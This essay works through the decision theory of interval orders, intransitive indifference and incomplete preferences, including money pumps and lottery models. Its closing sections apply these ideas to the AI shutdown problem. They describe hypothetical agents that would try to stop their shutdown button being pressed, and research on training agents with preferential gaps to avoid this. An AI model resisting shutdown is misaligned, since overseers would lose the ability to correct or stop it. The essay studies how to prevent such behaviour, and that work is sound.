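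A second difficulty, which Mongin considers more serious, is that people's preferences may depend on the state. A climber in fair physical shape might have the intransitive pattern for Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso. In excellent shape they would find all three climbs equally dull, and in poor shape equally horrendous. If the states are these three levels of fitness, only one contains a strict preference, but a cycle needs at least three such states.

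These objections restrict the argument but do not refute it, as Mongin accepts. Gustafsson needs only one possible situation in which the argument works, because he holds that whether someone is rational cannot depend on which situations they happen to meet. A climber would be in such a situation if they already knew they would be in fair shape, trusted the roulette wheel and did not care about its colours.

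The dominance principle itself is easier to resist. If the three states are equally probable, each lottery gives the agent a one-in-three chance of a, of b and of c. The lotteries differ only in which state yields which outcome, and each has an average utility of 9.4 for Luce's agent. By exchanging L1 for L2, the agent loses 0.6 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2 and gains 1.2 in state 3, so on average it gains nothing. Anyone who applies the dominance principle here counts the gain and ignores both losses, because each loss is below the threshold. But a difference too small for a strict preference can still have value, and two differences of 0.6 add up to 1.2, which is large enough for the agent to act on.

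A defender of thresholds can keep a weaker version of the principle, which requires that in every state the two outcomes be either equivalent (x E y) or strictly ranked in favour of the same lottery. This version does not apply to the three lotteries, because the agent prefers a to c but not b to c, so a and b are not equivalent. It also cannot produce a cycle among any other lotteries over a finite set of options. The recipe for finding intervals gives equivalent options the same lower endpoint and a strictly preferred option a higher one. So whenever the weaker principle ranks one lottery above another, the higher-ranked lottery has a higher average lower endpoint, weighted by the agent's probabilities. In a cycle, this average would have to rise at every step and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

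Gustafsson himself uses this kind of indirect comparison elsewhere in the book. He argues that someone who cannot taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two can still tell the cups apart, because only the cup with one lump tastes different from a cup with three. He could reply that cups that differ in this way may still be equally good. His argument succeeds against a person who insists that a and b are exactly equal in value, that b and c are too, and that a is nevertheless better than c, but not against someone who is indifferent only because the differences are too small to matter for a single choice. It also does not apply if the agent cannot compare the options at all, because then neither outcome is "at least as preferred" as the other. Raleigh points out more generally, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, that money-pump arguments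 for transitivity assume completeness.

### Thresholds for lotteries

An agent that rejects Gustafsson's principle still needs some way to choose between lotteries. Ordinary expected utility theory relies on an independence axiom, under which anyone who prefers x to y must also prefer a lottery that gives x with some probability, and z otherwise, to the same lottery with y in place of x. Koida (2021), in *Intransitive indifference with direction-dependent sensitivity*, points out that Fishburn showed in 1968 that this axiom rules out intransitive indifference for a semiorder over lotteries. Suppose a I b, b I c and a P c, and let m be a coin toss between a and c. By independence, the agent prefers a to m and m to c. The semiorder condition then requires it to prefer a to b or b to c, which contradicts its indifference between the two options in each pair.

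Theories of expected utility with a threshold therefore weaken the axiom. According to Koida, Vincke's *Linear Utility Functions on Semiordered Mixture Spaces* (1980) required independence only of a relation derived from the preferences, in which two lotteries tie exactly when they are equivalent. Nakamura's *Expected utility with an interval ordered structure* (1988) gives axioms for interval orders, with a threshold that can vary from one lottery to another. The threshold is linear, so a lottery's threshold is the average of the thresholds of its possible outcomes, and each lottery has an interval whose endpoints are the averages of its outcomes' endpoints. If a, b and c have the intervals [10, 11], [9.4, 10.4] and [8.8, 9.8], all three of Gustafsson's lotteries have the interval [9.4, 10.4] when the states are equally probable, and the agent is indifferent between them. With other probabilities,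 the agent may prefer some of them to others, but never in a cycle, because its preferences among lotteries also form an interval order.

Such an agent sometimes ignores seemingly obvious improvements. Suppose two lotteries are identical except that, with a probability of one in ten, the first gives a where the second gives c. Their expected utilities differ by only 0.12, so Luce's agent is indifferent. This violates even the weaker dominance principle, which many decision theorists would consider a fault.

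Koida's own theory can avoid this fault by letting the threshold depend on both lotteries. The agent may then notice even the smallest improvement when one lottery is clearly better, but need a large difference when each has some advantage. In an example that Koida adapts from Fishburn, a person prefers $101 to $100 but has no preference between either sum and a coin toss between $50 and $200. Suppose they also prefer a coin toss between $51 and $201 to the original one, but have no preference between this new toss and either sum. Because the person is now sensitive to every dollar, their preferences contain the 2+2 pattern. The preferences therefore no longer form an interval order, and the person is vulnerable to the pump with four offers.

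## Are interval orders a model of incomplete preferences?

Fishburn's axioms use only strict preference, so they leave open whether an agent with no strict preference between two options finds them equally good or cannot compare them. The same interval order can describe someone who is often indifferent or someone who is often undecided.

### Two readings

Decision theorists usually start from weak preference ("at least as preferred as") and call preferences complete if, of any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. So we have to decide what counts as weak preference before we can ask whether an interval order is complete.

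On the *indifference reading*, the agent weakly prefers x to y whenever it does not strictly prefer y to x. Its preferences are then complete, but weak preference is not transitive. Luce's agent strictly prefers a to c, but has no strict preference between a and b or between b and c. It therefore weakly prefers c to b and b to a, but not c to a.

On the *gap reading*, only equivalent options are tied, so the agent weakly prefers x to y when x P y or x E y. This relation is transitive. For example, if x P y and y E z, then x P z by the definition of equivalence. But it is incomplete. For Luce's agent, a and b are neither ranked nor equivalent, so there is a preferential gap between them.

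The two readings agree only for weak orders, in which I and E coincide. Every other interval order is complete and intransitive on one reading, and transitive and incomplete on the other. A similar pair appears in economic models of choice under uncertainty, where an agent may consider several probability distributions. In Truman Bewley's model, the agent weakly prefers x to y only if x does at least as well under every distribution, which makes its preferences transitive but often incomplete. With "justifiable" preferences, x needs to do at least as well under only one distribution, which makes the preferences complete but often intransitive. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) examines a wider family of preferences that may lack both properties.

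### What choices can reveal

If preferences are complete, an observer can more or less infer them from a person's choices. Danan, in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that this is harder without completeness, partly because an undecided person who has to choose still picks an option. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises the same problem for the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values, since the people who supply the data must generally state a preference between each pair of answers they compare.

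Eliaz and Ok (2006) argue in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* that choices may nevertheless separate indifference from indecisiveness. Suppose we know, for every menu, all the options a person would be willing to take. Under the standard axiom of revealed preference, someone who is willing to take c when b is available must also be willing to take c from any larger menu from which they would take b. Luce's agent violates this axiom if it is willing to take any option that nothing else on the menu beats. It would take either b or c from a menu of those two, but only a or b once a is added. Eliaz and Ok build a theory of choice on a weaker version of the axiom.

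The menus show that b and c are not equivalent, because adding a affects them differently. But the indifference reading predicts exactly the same menus, so the menus do not show that the agent is unable to compare b and c. That conclusion also requires assuming that real indifference is transitive, which Luce denied.

Letting people postpone a choice gives further evidence. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), some participants departed from rational choice by deferring, not by choosing inconsistently. For most of them, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained the data better than rational choice. The model's decision maker chooses when one option is best and defers otherwise, so on the gap reading Luce's agent would choose between a and c but put off choosing between a and b. An agent that is merely indifferent has no obvious reason to wait, especially if waiting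 costs something. But deferral may tell us more about whether people expect to learn something than about whether they can compare the options. A coffee drinker who wants less sugar but cannot taste the difference might pay to see the labels, while someone torn between two careers might not pay for time to think if they expect to be just as torn next week.

In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each alternative an upper and a lower utility, much like Fishburn's endpoints, and use aggregate choices instead of individual menus to bound the distribution of these utilities. They also show that, with an instrumental variable (roughly, something that may affect choices but is unrelated to preferences), data can reject the hypothesis that all consumers have complete preferences. They apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. Such a variable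 can affect only choices that preferences leave open, but it would sway a voter with Luce's threshold as easily as an undecided one, so this evidence does not favour the gap reading either.

### Improving one option, then the other

Philosophers often distinguish a gap in preference from an exact tie by making one option slightly better or worse. Any such change breaks a tie, but at least some changes leave a gap in place. Whether intervals can represent the gap depends on how many changes leave it in place, and on which side.

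Suppose someone cannot choose between a job in Paris (A) and a job in Rome (B). Let A+ be the Paris job with a small raise. The person prefers A+ to A but still cannot rank either against B. A semiorder can represent this, with a threshold of 1 and utilities of 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.2 for A+.

Suppose we add a second raise, so that the person prefers A++ to A+ and A+ to A, but B remains unranked against all three. This is the same pattern as with the flat known only from an advertisement, which an interval order allows and a semiorder does not. We can give B an interval long enough to overlap the short intervals of every version of the Paris job, however many raises we add.

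Finally, the employer in Rome offers a raise too. The person prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but cannot rank A+ against B or B+ against A, as with the seaside and mountain holidays. Fishburn's second condition forbids this pattern, because it requires the person to prefer A+ to B or B+ to A. So if the person still hesitates after the raise in Paris, any raise in Rome that they care about must make them prefer Rome to the original Paris job. Someone who cannot weigh the two cities against each other would be unlikely to behave like that.

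Interval orders can miss an obvious preference even in the case of the advertised flat. The person would surely prefer the same flat at a slightly lower rent. But if the interval for the cheaper version is almost as long and only slightly higher, the two intervals overlap, which in the theory means the person has no preference. The intervals don't capture the fact that whatever is unknown about the flat is the same at both rents.

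Gustafsson assumes that gaps are symmetrical, so a gap that persists when one option is made slightly worse should also persist when the other is. He also stipulates that every gap persists under some loss to at least one of the options. Together these assumptions turn every gap into the forbidden pattern of two pairs, so the agents in his argument for completeness never have interval orders. This gives the gap reading an advantage, since an interval order with gaps escapes both his lottery argument and his pump with four offers. But it escapes the pump only because its gaps are asymmetrical, and few real cases of incomparability seem to be asymmetrical in this way.

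### Several utility functions

A more natural model of the two jobs uses several utility functions, with the agent preferring x to y when all of them rank x higher. Suppose one function assigns A, A+, B and B+ the values 10, 11, 0 and 1, and another assigns them 0, 1, 10 and 11. Both rank each job higher with the raise than without it, but they rank any two jobs in different cities in opposite orders.

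*Partial Representations of Orderings* (Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon, 2024) reports that every transitive weak preference can be represented by a set of utility functions, if ties and weakly higher values are handled suitably. It adds that the result does not apply to interval orders and semiorders, because their weak preference need not be transitive. This is true on the indifference reading, which the paper adopts, but on the gap reading weak preference is transitive, so the representation exists.

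Similar results hold for uncertain prospects. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, drops completeness from a standard set of axioms and obtains a convex set of expected utilities instead of a single one. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) extends the approach to a quantum setting and cites Robert Aumann's remark that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory.

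We could turn several functions back into intervals by recording only each option's lowest and highest values. A would get [0, 10] and A+ would get [1, 11]. These intervals overlap, so the preference for the raise disappears even though both functions agree on it.

Using several functions creates its own problem when the options include lotteries. Suppose a third job, C, is worth 4 on both functions. A coin toss between A and B has an expected value of 5 on both, so the agent prefers the toss to C, although it prefers neither A nor B to C. This violates a principle that Lederman (2023) calls Negative Dominance in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. The principle requires that anyone who prefers one lottery to another prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Lederman shows that it conflicts with the independence axiom if preferences are incomplete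 on a rich enough set of options.

In Nakamura's theory, the endpoints of a lottery's interval are the averages of its outcomes' endpoints. The theory therefore satisfies Negative Dominance. If the average lower endpoint of one lottery exceeds the average upper endpoint of another, then some outcome of the first has a lower endpoint above the upper endpoint of some outcome of the second. The theory can satisfy Negative Dominance because it weakens independence.

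Interval orders also avoid a puzzle known as Opaque Sweetening. Suppose A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B, but A+ and B are unranked, as are B+ and A. One gamble gives A+ on heads and B+ on tails, and another gives B on heads and A on tails. The first gamble offers the same chances of better outcomes, but its outcome is not better on heads or on tails. The puzzle is whether an agent must prefer the first gamble, and *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the view that it must. In this form, the puzzle requires the pattern of two pairs, which interval orders rule out.

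### The dispute about AI agents

Completeness matters in AI safety because of a coherence argument. According to this argument, highly capable AI agents will maximise expected utility, because they will not follow a plan that is worse by their own standards than another they could have followed, and any agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes do so. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines this argument for systems at least as cognitively capable as humans, and suggests that the goals they are likely to develop sometimes matter more than how we model their decisions.

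Such agents may resist being switched off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to stop anyone pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. An agent with complete preferences would not interfere only if it were exactly indifferent between the two outcomes, and almost any change would end that indifference. Thornley therefore proposed giving agents preferential gaps.

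In 2023 Thornley also argued that no theorem supports the coherence argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a continuity condition. Their theorem does not concern exploitation. The complete class theorem concerns dominated plans, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. The coherence argument must therefore rely on money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how agents choose.

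The simplest money pump against preferential gaps has the same form as the free-swap pump against Luce's agent. The agent swaps A for B, and then B for A−, a slightly worse version of A. Thornley answers with a rule that the agent never choose an option it strictly disprefers to one it turned down earlier. After giving up A, the agent therefore keeps B rather than swapping it for A−. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows the offers in advance and can reason backwards, the rule never makes it act against a preference.

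Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind because A is no longer available at the second offer. He argues that having given it up is a sunk cost and that only the options still open should matter. He may be right about rationality, but the coherence argument is a prediction about how agents will behave. An AI agent that takes its own history into account avoids the loss whether or not it is rational to do so.

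Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the idea into a formal choice rule. From the acceptable plans still open, the agent picks one that no other such plan strictly dominated earlier. Petersen proves that this prevents the agent from following dominated plans, even under uncertainty. The proofs assume that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one, so it matters which of our two readings we adopt. On the indifference reading, Luce's agent violates the assumption, because it weakly prefers c to b and b to a, but strictly prefers a to c. Petersen builds on a rule that removes every option that is strictly worse than another, and then every option tied with one already removed. For this agent, the rule would remove c, then b, then a, leaving nothing to choose. On the gap reading there are no ties, so the rule removes only c.

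#### Do incomplete agents gain by becoming complete?

The main opposing case is Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). John and David share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both prefer it. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both and David ranks it above both. John therefore vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract under which, with certain probabilities, John gives up his veto on the first swap and David gives up his on the second. If they choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, the only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which is a change both prefer.

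Wentworth and Lorell apply this argument to any agent that prefers one option to another and ranks neither against a third. Intransitive indifference is this pattern, so if the argument works, it works against every interval order that is not a weak order, on either reading. The pizza preferences are a semiorder, since we can represent them with a threshold of 1 and utilities of 0 for cheese, 2 for mushroom, 2.6 for anchovy, 3.2 for pepperoni and 5 for sausage. If both men give up their vetoes, they rank the toppings by these utilities and ignore the threshold.

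In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that John and David do badly because they consider one swap at a time. If they foresaw the chance to get pepperoni, they would accept anchovy first, and if they didn't, they would not notice the loss and would have no reason to change their preferences. A designer with more foresight might change their preferences, but the change need not help. Suppose an agent without foresight takes A with probability p and B otherwise. Half the time, taking B would have led to an offer of A+, and the other half, taking A would have led to an offer of B+. The agent misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so a fixed preference between A and B gains nothing.

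Wentworth answered that real agents may plan ahead without knowing which offers will come, and that small decision trees model their surroundings poorly. Thornley extended the rule to uncertain offers by treating "accept anchovy" as a lottery over what might follow. But Wentworth also observed that the agents in Thornley's examples are indifferent to having their preferences completed. Thornley conceded that this remains a problem.

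A further objection is that the choice rule gradually completes the agent's preferences. Petersen argues that this does not happen if the agent knows its possible future choices, and happens only to a limited extent if new options surprise it. Wentworth replied that an agent that knows its possible future choices picks a plan at the outset and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. If it happened to pick a plan in which its shutdown button stays unpressed, it might then stop anyone from pressing the button. This seems to me the strongest objection, because what the agent does later matters more for safety than the fact that it could have picked another plan.

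By 2026 the dispute had turned to trained agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds while having no preference between games of different lengths. The agents learned to choose among the possible lengths almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed. Thorstad objects that such agents can miss out on many coins. If pressing a button extends a game from two steps to five, an ordinary agent presses it whenever that brings more coins, while the trained agent often does not, however many more it would bring. Thorstad also doubts that existing arguments show that agents would resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. If those arguments fail, giving up the coins might achieve little.

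#### What an interval order would add

The participants argue about incompleteness in general. Petersen cites neither Luce nor Fishburn, and Wentworth and Lorell do not call their example a semiorder.

An agent with an interval order can avoid pumps more simply than by following any of these rules, by always choosing the available option with the highest lower endpoint, l. A strictly preferred option always has the higher lower endpoint, so the agent never acts against a strict preference. It also never ends up with one option when it could have kept another that it strictly prefers. But this policy makes the agent act as if its preferences were complete. If its intervals for lotteries follow Nakamura's theory, it maximises expected utility, with l as the utility function. The agent need not maximise l, since it could equally well maximise r or leave some choices to chance under a rule like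 Petersen's.

Interval orders are of little use for Thornley's purpose, however. Suppose an agent prefers more coins to fewer within short games and within long games, but has no preference between any short game and any long one. Its preferences contain the pattern of two pairs that Fishburn's condition excludes. Petersen's limit on how far preferences can become complete suits this agent well, because it assumes that the options divide into classes and that the agent ranks options only within a class. An interval order can have at most two such classes, and one of them must consist of options that the agent ranks against nothing else, like the flat known only from the advertisement. To represent this agent by intervals, we would have to add a preference between some short game and some long one, and the agent could then have a reason to influence when it is switched off.
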